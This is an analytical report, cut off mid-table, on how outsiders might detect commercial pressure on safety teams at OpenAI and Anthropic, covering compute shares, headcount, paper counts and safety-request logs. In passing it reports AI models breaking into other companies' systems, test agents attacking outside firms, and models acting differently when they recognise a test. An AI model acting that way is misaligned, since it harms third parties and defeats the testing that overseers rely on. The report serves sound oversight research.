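# Indicators of commercial pressure on safety teams at AI developers

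## What commercial pressure on a safety function is, and how an indicator could show it

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ people to work out what could go wrong with a system before the company trains it further or sells it. These people, and the officers and committees they answer to, form the company's safety function. They assess risk, build safeguards and can object to a training run or a release. Commercial pressure is the push that revenue, funding, competitors or launch dates exert on decisions that should be based on safety.

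A regulator or reporter may want to know whether the need for revenue is weakening the safety function at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or at its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude. But outsiders rarely see the meetings where someone asks for another month of testing. They have to infer the answer from indicators, or proxies, which are things they can measure, such as the share of staff who work on safety. To do that, they need a clear idea of what commercial pressure does inside a company.

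### The safety function and the four routes into it

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, describes safety work in stages. Staff identify risks, often by threat modelling (mapping step by step how a harm could come about). They run standard tests for dangerous skills, such as helping with a cyberattack, and have red teams (people who play the attacker) look for ways round the safeguards. Then someone compares the results with a criterion for acceptable risk. If the model falls short, the company can add safeguards, limit who gets access, release in stages or wait. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, a written policy on which risks trigger which safeguards. Many developers also publish a system card, a report on testing and risks, with each model.

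*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that companies in other high-risk industries separate the people who assess a risk from the people who decide whether to take it, so that commercial considerations do not prevail by default. Most AI developers have not yet done this. Of the twelve assessed, only OpenAI and the South Korean firm Naver scored above 25% for a board committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety, and seven scored zero for internal audit. The assessment covers written frameworks, so a company may have auditors its framework does not mention.

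Commercial pressure affects a safety function in four ways. The company gives it fewer resources, gives it less time, overrules its objections, or leaves its staff so sure they will be overruled that they never object.

A safety team's resources are its staff, money and computing power. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) cites OpenAI's disbanding of its "superalignment" team as a sign that leading firms neglect catastrophic risks. Trout describes it as the company's only team for controlling future superhuman systems.

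When a safety team lacks resources or time, its test results tend to make a model look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues note that red-teaming results vary with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and what tools the model can use, and that teams with little access or few resources often miss flaws. A team that needed six weeks and got two will tend to find fewer flaws, and a reader of the system card may be unable to tell whether it found few because the model is safe or because the testing was rushed.

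Safety objections leave a record, at least inside the company. A safety request is a recorded request by the safety function for resources, time, a fix, a restriction or a delay. An override is a decision to go ahead despite a recorded safety objection. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described a hypothetical override at Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can appoint four of the seven directors, but the seven co-founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders joins them. In Tallarita's scenario, a dispute arises over holding a model back for a couple of months of extra tests, and founders and employees could side against the trust and neutralise it.

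Self-censorship leaves no trace. An engineer who expects a request to be refused, or whose savings are in company shares, may decide not to make it. NPR put the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. Not everyone with equity stays silent. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote on X that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of surviving, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, from September 2026. But a record of zero overrides can mean either that the safety function wins its arguments or that it has stopped making them.

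### Where the pressure comes from

Investors have paid prices that only very fast growth can justify. Trout puts OpenAI's $300 billion valuation in March 2025 at about 75 times its last annual revenue, and Anthropic's $60 billion valuation at about 30 times. He adds that a start-up that spends far more than it earns pursues growth partly to survive. If it stalls, it loses its backers and then closes or sells itself, so its managers worry more about falling behind than about a rare catastrophe. The sums have since grown. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years. Developers have to earn a profit on that investment while keeping customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run.

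Bengio and colleagues observe that developers who delay a model for more testing risk losing market share to less careful competitors. OpenAI warned in its Charter of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", a passage quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Competition can also influence day-to-day research. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI researchers set an internal model to work on one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it.

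Launch dates put commercial pressure on safety testing. Final testing has to wait for a finished model, so when training runs late and the launch date doesn't move, less time is left for testing. Trout cites press reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. Commercial dates also fall close together. Stan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that, in one fortnight of June 2026, both companies called for a global slowdown in AI development, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public.

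The share offering is the newest source of commercial pressure. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion in a private placement. It was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day but had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Legal experts told NPR that concern for the share price may cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose board must balance shareholders' interests with a social mission. That gives directors legal room to put safety first, but some investors might value the shares less because of it, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

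Nearly all of this evidence is about incentives. It makes commercial pressure likely but doesn't show how that pressure affects the people who test models.

### The case that safety sells

Developers can also have commercial reasons to fund safety work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety and careful developers can still succeed commercially.

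This view has reasonable economic support. Trout argues that buyers treat safety as part of quality when the faults hurt them. A chatbot that invents a company policy embarrasses the business that installed it, banks hesitate to give core work to an unreliable model, and a developer that fixes such faults gains an advantage over its competitors. When products are close substitutes, some economic models predict that firms will overinvest in safety, because they add safety improvements to win each other's customers.

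The argument weakens as harms become rarer and fall more on people who are not customers. Buyers cannot see whether a developer has made a remote catastrophe less likely, so reducing that risk wins few sales. Safety research also costs roughly the same however much a firm sells, so each additional rival leaves the firm with fewer sales from which to recover that cost. Rivals can also copy the results. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that a developer has less reason to spend money preventing harm that falls on outsiders.

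It is unclear how strong these effects are in practice. Pollution is a well-studied case of firms harming outsiders. Trout found one study in which firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it. For AI, he relies on a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to get higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples in the question included everyday harms such as biased decisions. That fits his view that developers neglect catastrophic risks in particular, but the survey measures opinion, not spending. Trout works for an AI insurance firm and recommends compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, which is a reason to check his conclusion against other people's, though most of the economic literature he draws on is by others.

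An accident can quickly change how a company weighs safety against other work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reported in November that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August. Fear of lawsuits and of losing customers, which is also a commercial motive, probably played some part in that move.

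An indicator that reports only total spending on "safety" could be misleading. Commercial pressure may lead a developer to spend more on reliability, because customers notice it, and less on catastrophic risk, because they don't notice that work. Total spending could rise even while spending on catastrophic risk falls.

### Pressure and its effect

A developer can face heavy commercial pressure without giving in to it. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed for share offerings in June 2026. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) describes how, by September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling a listing "ill-advised" while Anthropic pursued a valuation of $2 trillion. OpenAI then ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety. Anthropic went ahead, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day to take as long as necessary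 over training and deployment and not to give in to business pressure.

Two companies in similar positions made opposite choices, and neither choice shows much about the state of their safety functions. Some sceptics told Hindustan Times that both companies had financial reasons to put off a listing. A delayed release that loses revenue would be better evidence than Amodei's promise, which cost nothing when he made it.

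The same caution applies to what staff and developers say about decisions not yet made. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's summary of her story, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some employees fear that executives will put profit before safety. Anthropic answered that it may hold releases back even at a cost.

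A safety function can also be weak for non-commercial reasons. In 2026, Anthropic and its testing partner, a start-up named Irregular, accidentally left test systems connected to the internet, and Anthropic's test agents attacked outside companies. Haste or ordinary carelessness might explain the mistake, and Hindustan Times did not link it to any deadline. Another reason is that the science is immature. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current methods do not reliably find dangerous capabilities before release, partly because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Even a team with all the money and time it asked for would therefore miss some dangerous capabilities.

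### Four tests for an indicator

Commercial pressure should be able to change an indicator through at least one of the four routes. The number of days spent on testing easily meets this requirement, since a fixed launch date cuts testing time directly. A company's valuation is not enough by itself because it measures how much money is at stake, and a company worth a trillion dollars can still give its testers the month they want.

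An indicator should also have few rival explanations. Testing time may fall because software now does work that people used to do by hand. Resignations are even harder to interpret. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought that the company and its competitors were building something that could destroy humanity, and he might have left for that reason even if the company had no investors. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew, but growth to more than 5,000 people could strain a culture even without pressure to increase revenue.

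The third requirement is that an indicator be hard to game, meaning hard to improve without improving what it is meant to show. For example, a company can quickly relabel its reliability engineers as safety staff to raise its reported safety headcount. Gaming is a greater risk for any figure that investors or regulators start to watch, because a measure tends to lose its value once people are judged by it (Goodhart's law).

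Finally, readings should be comparable between firms and over time. The main difficulty is the denominator, the total from which a share is calculated. For example, the safety share of compute is the part of a stated pool of computing power that goes to safety work. If one developer's pool is the computing power it uses for research and another's also includes what it uses to serve customers, their percentages aren't comparable. Baselines cause similar confusion. Amodei compared AI-assisted development to a car that used to do 60 miles an hour and could now do 200, and said that Anthropic would perhaps drive at 90, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. That is less than half the possible speed but 50% faster than the old one.

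Few indicators will do well on all four. Headcounts are easy to compare, but companies can easily game them. A public resignation is hard for a company to fake, but it has many possible causes.

### How far a reading should move a belief

The likelihood ratio puts a number on how much a reading is worth:

likelihood ratio = P(reading given pressure) / P(reading given no pressure)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a given indicator reading at a firm whose safety function is under commercial pressure, divided by the probability of seeing it at a firm whose safety function is not. A reader can update a starting belief (the prior) by converting it to odds, multiplying by the ratio, and converting the result back to a probability.

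Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of firms under commercial pressure cut their testing time, and 40% of other firms do too. The ratio of these rates is 60/40, or 1.5. An observer who starts with a 50% belief that a firm is under pressure has odds of 1 to 1. Seeing a cut raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%. The increase is small because so many other firms also cut their testing time. If only 6% of them did, the ratio would be 10 and the probability would rise to 91%. Finding no cut lowers the probability from 50% to 40%, because 40% of firms under pressure make no cut, compared with 60% of other firms, a ratio of 40/60.

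All four tests bear on this fraction. A stronger causal link raises the numerator, and rival explanations raise the denominator. Gaming lowers the numerator, because the firms with the most to hide learn to avoid triggering the indicator. If only 45% of firms under pressure still showed the cut, the same observer's estimate would end at 53%. Without comparability, the two percentages describe different things and the fraction is meaningless.

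Real percentages would be hard to get because they would require one group of developers known to be under commercial pressure and another known to be free of it. The leading companies are few and mostly compete with one another. Estimates will rest on judgement for some time, so it is safer to give a range for the ratio than a single value. The result is also only a probability that pressure exists, and determining whether the safety function has yielded to it requires separate evidence.

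Observers are most likely to go wrong when they add a second sign. If it has the same ratio of 1.5 and is independent of the first, the odds become 2.25 to 1 and the probability 69%. Independent means that, among firms under commercial pressure, those with the first sign are no more likely than the rest to show the second, and that the same holds among other firms. Signs that come from one rushed launch are not independent, because the launch shortens testing, the short testing leaves the system card thin, and a tester resigns over both. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each of these three signs counts the same launch three times.

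The correct multiplier for a second sign is its rate among firms under commercial pressure divided by its rate among other firms, counting only firms that already show the first sign. If 90% of pressured firms with short testing also publish a thin system card, and 85% of other firms with short testing do, the multiplier is about 1.06.

| What the observer has seen | Multiplier | Odds of pressure | Probability |
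|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Short testing | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Short testing and an independent second sign | 1.5 × 1.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| Short testing and a thin system card from the same launch | 1.5 × 1.06 | 1.59 to 1 | 61% |

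## Safety spending, headcount and computing power

Outsiders ask what share of a developer's money, staff or computing power ("compute") goes to safety to judge whether its safety function is short of resources. The answer depends on how the developer chooses to calculate that share, so two companies that treat their safety teams identically can publish very different percentages.

### How to build a safety share

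The arithmetic is a single division:

safety share = resources used for safety work / all resources in the chosen pool, over the same period

The share of research compute that goes to safety depends on which work is counted as safety work. Testing whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen has little purpose except safety, but much other work is dual-purpose. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to do something its developers never intended, and also makes it easier to sell. Suppose that, of every 100 units of compute in a research pool, 4 go to work with no purpose except safety and 8 go to dual-purpose work. The safety share is 4% if the developer leaves out the dual-purpose work, 8% if it counts half of it, and 12% if it counts all of it.

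The denominator of a safety percentage can be research compute, total compute or even revenue, and the same amount of safety work is a larger percentage of a smaller total.

Computing power also has to be measured in a common unit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each developer keep a database of every job it runs, recording the chip-hours used, the type of chip, and the model and data involved. Newer chips do more work per hour, so the developer has to weight the hours by chip type before adding them up. If safety researchers mostly get older chips, an unweighted count will overstate their share of the company's computing power.

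The safety team's share of computing power also depends on the period measured, because large training runs come and go while safety work may continue at a steadier rate. A team that uses 6 units every week has a 5% share when a large run raises the pool to 120 units and a 10% share in a quiet week when the pool is 60. Averaging over a year evens this out and leaves the company less room to pick a flattering week.

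### Anthropic's figure for one week in July

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. During the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the compute used for AI R&D went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* This is a share of R&D compute only, so it excludes the compute used to answer customers' questions. Safety work included alignment (getting models to behave as people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

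According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic called its estimates conservative and said that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety because some safety research depends more on human expertise. Infobae adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a large frontier model. These reasonable caveats all suggest that 6% understates the company's effort. But a one-week sample can mislead in either direction, and readers cannot tell whether that week was typical.

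Press accounts disagree about a second figure, 12%. Infobae reported that 12% of the compute directed by AI agents in R&D went to safety projects. Business Today and Mint were less explicit, giving the 6% and then writing that for AI-driven R&D "the share was about 12%", which most readers will take as Infobae did. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported instead that AI-driven work made up about 12% of all R&D compute, which would make the figure a measure of automation, not safety. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, merged the two numbers into a range, saying that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". That describes a narrower activity than safety work as a whole and a larger pool than R&D compute.

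If Infobae is right that safety took 12% of AI-driven compute but only 6% of all R&D compute, AI-driven work used at most half of the total, because 12% of any larger share would exceed 6% of the whole. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's R&D work in August and at least collaborated on more than 90% of it. Shares of work may not match shares of compute, but Infobae's version is more plausible if "AI-driven" means work that Claude leads than if it means all work in which Claude takes part. EconoTimes' version is possible under either meaning, so the 12% is unsafe to quote as a safety share. The 6% is more reliable because four of the five accounts agree on what it measures.

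Even if the 6% figure is reliable, it hardly changes the probability that Anthropic's safety function is under commercial pressure, because nobody knows what share a company free of such pressure would have. Mint reports that Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly. A series would be more informative than a single measurement if the definitions stay the same. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators monitor the metrics. It has urged other developers to publish comparable ones, while acknowledging that no standard method exists.

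### The same compute against three totals

Reuters reported that Anthropic's draft S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, included no figure for spending on safety research. Estimates of developers' safety budgets circulate widely but have no traceable source.

The filing does give totals against which safety spending could be compared. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divides the company's costs into serving paying customers, R&D, and sales and marketing. Safety research presumably falls under R&D, along with training new models. Tom's Hardware started with a compute bill of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 and subtracted $2.38 billion for serving customers and at most $0.64 billion for free access to Claude, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training,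 research and internal use.

Applying the July share of 6% to that estimate of $5.93 billion gives about $0.36 billion. The table compares this result with the company's other totals. It does the same for the first half of 2025, assuming only for comparison that the share was also 6% then.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
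| Training, research and internal use (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Safety compute at 6% of that estimate | $0.07 billion | $0.36 billion |
| Safety compute as a share of all compute | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Safety compute as a share of revenue | 6.2% | 2.2% |

These safety figures are illustrative. They extrapolate from one week to six months, and their inputs may not cover the same activities, because the estimate from Tom's Hardware includes internal use of Claude that Anthropic may not have counted as AI R&D. They also leave out salaries, which could be a large part of the cost of safety research.

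The table shows how much the choice of total matters. The company gives safety 6% of its research pool in both columns. A critic could correctly point out that safety's share of revenue fell by almost two thirds, and the company could correctly answer that its spending on safety compute rose fivefold. Revenue grew fourteenfold between the two periods, and no research budget was likely to grow that fast.

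A loose reading of the disclosure has a similar effect. Applying Ghaffary's upper figure of 12% to the whole compute bill would give $1.07 billion for the first half of 2026, three times the estimate above.

### Share, amount and need

Safety's share of the research pool can fall while spending on safety rises. If Anthropic had given safety 10% of the pool in the first half of 2025, it would have spent $0.12 billion on safety. A drop to 6% a year later would still have tripled that amount, because the pool had grown so much. With a 6% share, spending would have fallen only if the 2025 share had been above about 30%.

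Whether the amount or the share matters more depends on how safety work scales. Some tasks need about the same resources however large the company is. Checking one model for dangerous knowledge of biology takes a certain number of test runs, so the amount is the better guide for that kind of work. Other tasks grow with the company's models, since a more capable model can fail in more ways and each failure can do more damage. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which what researchers learn about safety depends on the share of compute they get, not the amount. If that is right, they learn less when their share falls, even if their budget is growing. The wording of a commitment also matters. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to date, which becomes a smaller part of the total as the company buys more.

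Neither the share nor the amount shows what the safety team needed. A team that asked for 15 units and got 6 has a larger share than one that asked for 5 and got 5, but it may have dropped more than half of its plans. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September, because it wanted the resources for another goal that it judged would benefit safety more. That may well have been a sensible choice, but if the resources stayed within safety work, the safety share would not have changed, even though one safety project was delayed by more than four months.

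The managers who divide up Anthropic's compute have a strong financial reason to keep the safety team's share small. Anthropic told investors that all uses share a single pool of compute and that customers want more than it has, so any chip a safety researcher uses could be earning money instead. Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not disclose how it decides the split. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. At that average rate, $0.36 billion of safety compute would have brought in about $2.4 billion if the company had sold it. The true figure is probably lower, because the customers still waiting may pay less than those already served.

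### Who should pay for more safety compute

A developer that gives safety more compute has to take it from something else. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether it should come from customers or from capability research, which makes models more powerful.

The model divides a developer's compute into three shares, which always add up to one:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customers. Gan starts from a scenario in which they are 50%, 5% and 45%. Total compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% for safety buys twice as much after half a year. Capability advances at a pace of

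φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where K is total compute, F is the level of capability already reached, and φ(F) captures the fact that better models speed up research. The exponent ε is one half in the main scenario. Halving the share for capability research therefore cuts its pace to about 71% of what it was, and not to 50%.

In the model, catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk builds up with every month that a powerful AI system is in use, and the rest comes from each increase in capability, at whatever speed the developer makes it. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later risk. If policy doesn't change, development reaches its endpoint in 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The 75% figure is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

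If extra compute for safety research comes from customers' share, capability research keeps its share and every new model arrives on time, but customers have less compute to use in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, progress slows down. Safety researchers then have longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives, though the world also spends longer exposed to the risk at each level. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the compute that will become available once development is finished.

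Where the compute for extra safety work should come from depends on how much this delay would hurt customers. If customers would end up with more than 63.5% of the compute after development ends, delay hurts them a lot, and Gan finds that the extra safety compute should come from their share. Below that threshold, some should come from capability research as well. In the scenario, customers would have 95% if the developer could turn all of its research compute over to them at once, and 45% if it could turn over none of it. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether chips bought for training are any good for serving customers.

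Gan then lets a regulator move compute from customers to safety and spend most of it early. Customers can lose at most the value of about two months of normal service. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. Cutting capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point. With a higher limit, more of the cuts shift to capability research, because each further cut hurts customers more than the last.

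Gan also applies the threshold to one leading developer's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than paying customers. In the model, capability research becomes the cheaper source of compute once its own share passes 64%, even if customers could use all the compute it frees. Gan concludes that on those accounts the compute should come from capability research. Anthropic's accounts fit that description, but some of its 73% is free access for users, who count as customers for the purposes of the model. Without free access and the illustrative $0.36 billion for safety, capability research and internal use have about 62% of the compute, just under the threshold. That is a low estimate because the figure for free access is a maximum, so the true share could be above or below 64%.

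Gan presents the numbers as the results of a scenario built on judgements about risk, so they are not forecasts. The model includes only one AI developer and represents its rivals as a deadline, so it cannot show how a competitor would respond. Gan used Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked its output.

Safety's share of research resources can rise without any extra safety work. If safety uses 6 units of a research pool of 100 and the developer cuts capability research by 20 units, the safety share rises to 7.5%. The slower pace may reduce risk, but the safety team has no more resources than before. The best plan under Gan's main assumptions starts with the highest ratio of safety compute to customer compute and lowers it later. A falling ratio could reflect good planning, so it is weak evidence of commercial pressure unless the developer also publishes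 how much it gives to capability research and to customers.

### Counting people

Headcount might seem to fill the gap that Anthropic admits to, since it counts the people whose work compute figures miss. It is also easy to understand, and a company cannot plausibly claim not to know how many people it employs.

A company's safety headcount depends on whom it counts as safety staff. When OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work after the Hugging Face break-in, a broad count would have risen sharply, but a count limited to people who test models and can object to a release might not have changed. Both counts are defensible, and a company can change its reported headcount by switching between them, without hiring anyone.

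Headcount is also a poor measure of effort. Ten engineers who each spend half the week on safety do the work of five full-time engineers, but a company could report them as ten. Records of how staff spend their time would be a better measure, if developers kept them and outsiders could see them.

Automation is making headcounts harder to interpret. Mint reported that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company had about 5,300 employees. An agent is not equivalent to an employee, but a safety researcher who directs dozens of them may get through far more work than the same person did two years ago, so a safety team could shrink without doing less. A safety team could also do a smaller share of the company's research without shrinking, if capability researchers get most of the agents. Both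 changes would show up in the safety team's share of computing power, because agents run on chips, but not in its headcount.

Growth affects headcount shares just as it affects spending. If a company grows from 2,000 employees to 5,000 and its safety staff grows from 200 to 300, the safety team is 50% larger, but its share of headcount has fallen from 10% to 6%. Most of the new employees may work in sales or customer support, and it is unclear why the number of people testing models should keep pace with them. It makes more sense to compare safety staff with research staff, or with the number of models the company releases in a year.

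The closure of a whole team, such as OpenAI's superalignment group, is probably the most informative event, because it has a date and cannot result from a change in definitions. An outsider would still want to know where the people went and whether they kept the same work and access to compute.

### Counting papers

Outsiders can count published research without the company's help. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, the team identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

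Companies contributed to 2,540 papers on generative AI, of which 383, or about 15%, were about safety. For universities the share was about 12%. Companies have good reason not to publish how they make their models more capable, because rivals would copy the methods. This secrecy reduces their total number of papers and raises the safety share, so the higher figure does not show that companies care more about safety than universities do.

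The topics of the companies' papers may be more informative than the number of papers. Strauss and colleagues found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on problems that appear once people use the models, such as bias, had declined. Only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or legal liability for the company. The team attributes this to business incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise faults in a product it is selling.

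That seems to conflict with Trout's argument that commercial pressure favours the kinds of safety that customers notice. If he is right, companies should be working hard on hallucinations (answers that a model makes up) and other everyday faults, the subjects that Strauss and colleagues found neglected. Both could be right if companies do this work but don't publish it. A method that makes a chatbot more reliable is worth money, and a study of how often it gives bad medical advice could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Published papers would then show what a company is willing to discuss, which may be nearly the opposite of what it spends money on. The data also end in March 2025, before much of the revenue growth that makes the question pressing.

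Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* is a smaller count, covering 86 posts from Anthropic's research pages, 59 from OpenAI's blog and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A Google model classified each item as safety work or not from its title. Over time the safety share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. It fell clearly at Anthropic, which looks more like a warning sign because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

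Readers soon found problems with the comparison. One pointed out that the count had missed a separate alignment site where Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts. Another noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share, and that none of the three companies publishes most of its work on making language models more capable. Finke accepted that the analysis needed a second version, and had already said that it measured something accurately but that its connection to the real question was doubtful. The decline at Anthropic may be genuine, or it may come from a change in where the company posts its work. It is not good evidence of commercial pressure until someone repeats the count with the missing posts included.

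Papers also take months to appear and vary widely in size. A blog post that took a week counts as much as a project that occupied twenty people for a year. Weighting each paper by its number of authors, as Finke suggests, would improve the count but still leave out any work the company decided not to publish.

### Relabelling product work as safety

All of these measures depend on the definition of "safety", which the company usually chooses. The easiest way to improve the figures is to relabel existing work. If Anthropic reclassified product work worth 3% of its research pool (about $0.18 billion on the estimate above) as safety work, its safety share would rise from 6% to 9%. Its commitment would appear to have grown by half, with no change in how it used its computing power.

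The dual-purpose work described earlier is the easiest to relabel as safety work, because a company can do so without saying anything false. Making a model refuse fewer harmless questions is a product improvement, but the team that does it may also handle harmful ones. Defending the company's servers protects the public from stolen models and also protects the company's trade secrets. An accountant would have trouble proving the safety label wrong in either case. Real safety research can also make models more capable, as Gan points out, so a project that helped the product may still have been safety work.

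Proposals to slow down AI development also depend on how companies classify their work. They would limit the compute that companies use to improve their models, which gives companies a reason to label that work as something else. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with a developer whose capability research drops from 66% of its compute to 20%. Under a limit that tight, each project moved out of the capability category frees up compute for another capability project. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore want a definition that still works when companies change or redescribe their projects to escape it. When in doubt, they would count a project as capability research, since they consider it much worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to include some that doesn't. They note that the simplest safe definition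 would count everything an AI company does as capability research, but that would prevent the company from spending its remaining compute on safety.

A safety share could follow the same principle and leave out any project whose purpose is in doubt. The figure would be too low, but hard to inflate. Westover and Sheffield ignore activities that use very little compute, because those hardly affect the speed of AI progress. That does not carry over to safety work, where a few people reading transcripts may find the most important flaw while using almost no compute.

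These arguments about incentives do not show that any developer has relabelled its work, but they are a reason to ask for more than a single percentage. A breakdown that separates research on catastrophic risks from reliability, security and the monitoring of misuse is much more useful, because moving work from one category to another would show up as a fall in the first. If a company changes its definition, it should also recalculate its earlier figures under the new one, as companies do when they change their accounting rules. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a rise from 6% to 9% reflects new safety work or a new label unless outsiders check the underlying records.

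## Safety requests that are refused, postponed or overridden

Safety spending looks very different when compared with what the safety function asked for. If a developer kept a log of safety requests and published the totals, outsiders could see how often managers turned safety staff down and on what grounds.

### What a usable log would hold

The log needs an entry for every safety request and every recorded objection to a training run or release. The table shows a hypothetical entry.

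| Field | Invented entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Three more weeks to test whether a model can attack computer networks | Separates requests for time from requests for staff, chips, fixes or restrictions |
| Severity | High, as rated by the tester on the day of filing | Keeps a refused emergency from counting the same as a refused convenience |
| Who decided | The head of product | Identifies decisions by people who also answer for the launch date |
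| Decision and reason | One week granted, because the launch date was already public | Records any commercial reason and how much of the request the tester got |
| Time taken | Nine days | Exposes slow answers, which can have the same effect as a refusal |
| What happened afterwards | A customer found a flaw in the untested area two months after launch | Lets a reviewer judge the decision later |

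Managers know that others may read the reasons they record, so commercial pressure may not show there, even though that is where it should be easiest to see. A manager can write "the evidence of risk is insufficient" instead of "the launch date is fixed" without lying. It is harder to disguise who made the decision. The log also has to record how much of a request the manager granted. The tester in the example asked for three weeks and got one, which would probably be recorded as "granted" if the only options were "granted" and "refused".

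### Refusal rate, override rate and age

Three figures follow from such a log:

refusal rate = requests refused / requests decided

override rate = objections overridden / objections decided

age of an open request = today's date − date of filing

Denying a tester extra chips is a refusal, while releasing a model despite the tester's written objection is an override. If the tester had also asked for a delay, the release would be both, so adding the two rates would count it twice. For open requests, the median age and the age of the oldest are more useful than the average, which may not reveal that one urgent request has waited for months.

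Requests also differ greatly in importance, which a plain refusal rate ignores. Suppose a safety team files 50 requests in a year, of which 40 are minor, 8 serious and 2 critical. If managers refuse only the two critical requests, the refusal rate is 4%. If each minor request counts as 1, each serious one as 5 and each critical one as 25, the total is 130 and the refused requests account for 50 of it, so the weighted refusal rate is 38%. A second company with the same 50 requests refuses only five minor ones. Its plain rate is higher, at 10%, but its weighted rate is only 4%.

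The weights are arbitrary, however. With a weight of 10 for critical requests, the first company's rate drops from 38% to 20%. A developer would do better to publish how many requests were filed and refused at each level of severity, so readers can choose their own weights. Testers may exaggerate severity to get what they want, and managers may downgrade a request before refusing it, so the log should keep the original rating beside any later one.

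### Two labs with misleading refusal rates

Even a carefully weighted refusal rate has a serious flaw, because it covers only the requests that people make. In a hypothetical example, two labs each have 100 equally important safety needs. Staff at Lab A request all 100, while staff at Lab B request only 40 because they expect managers to refuse.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
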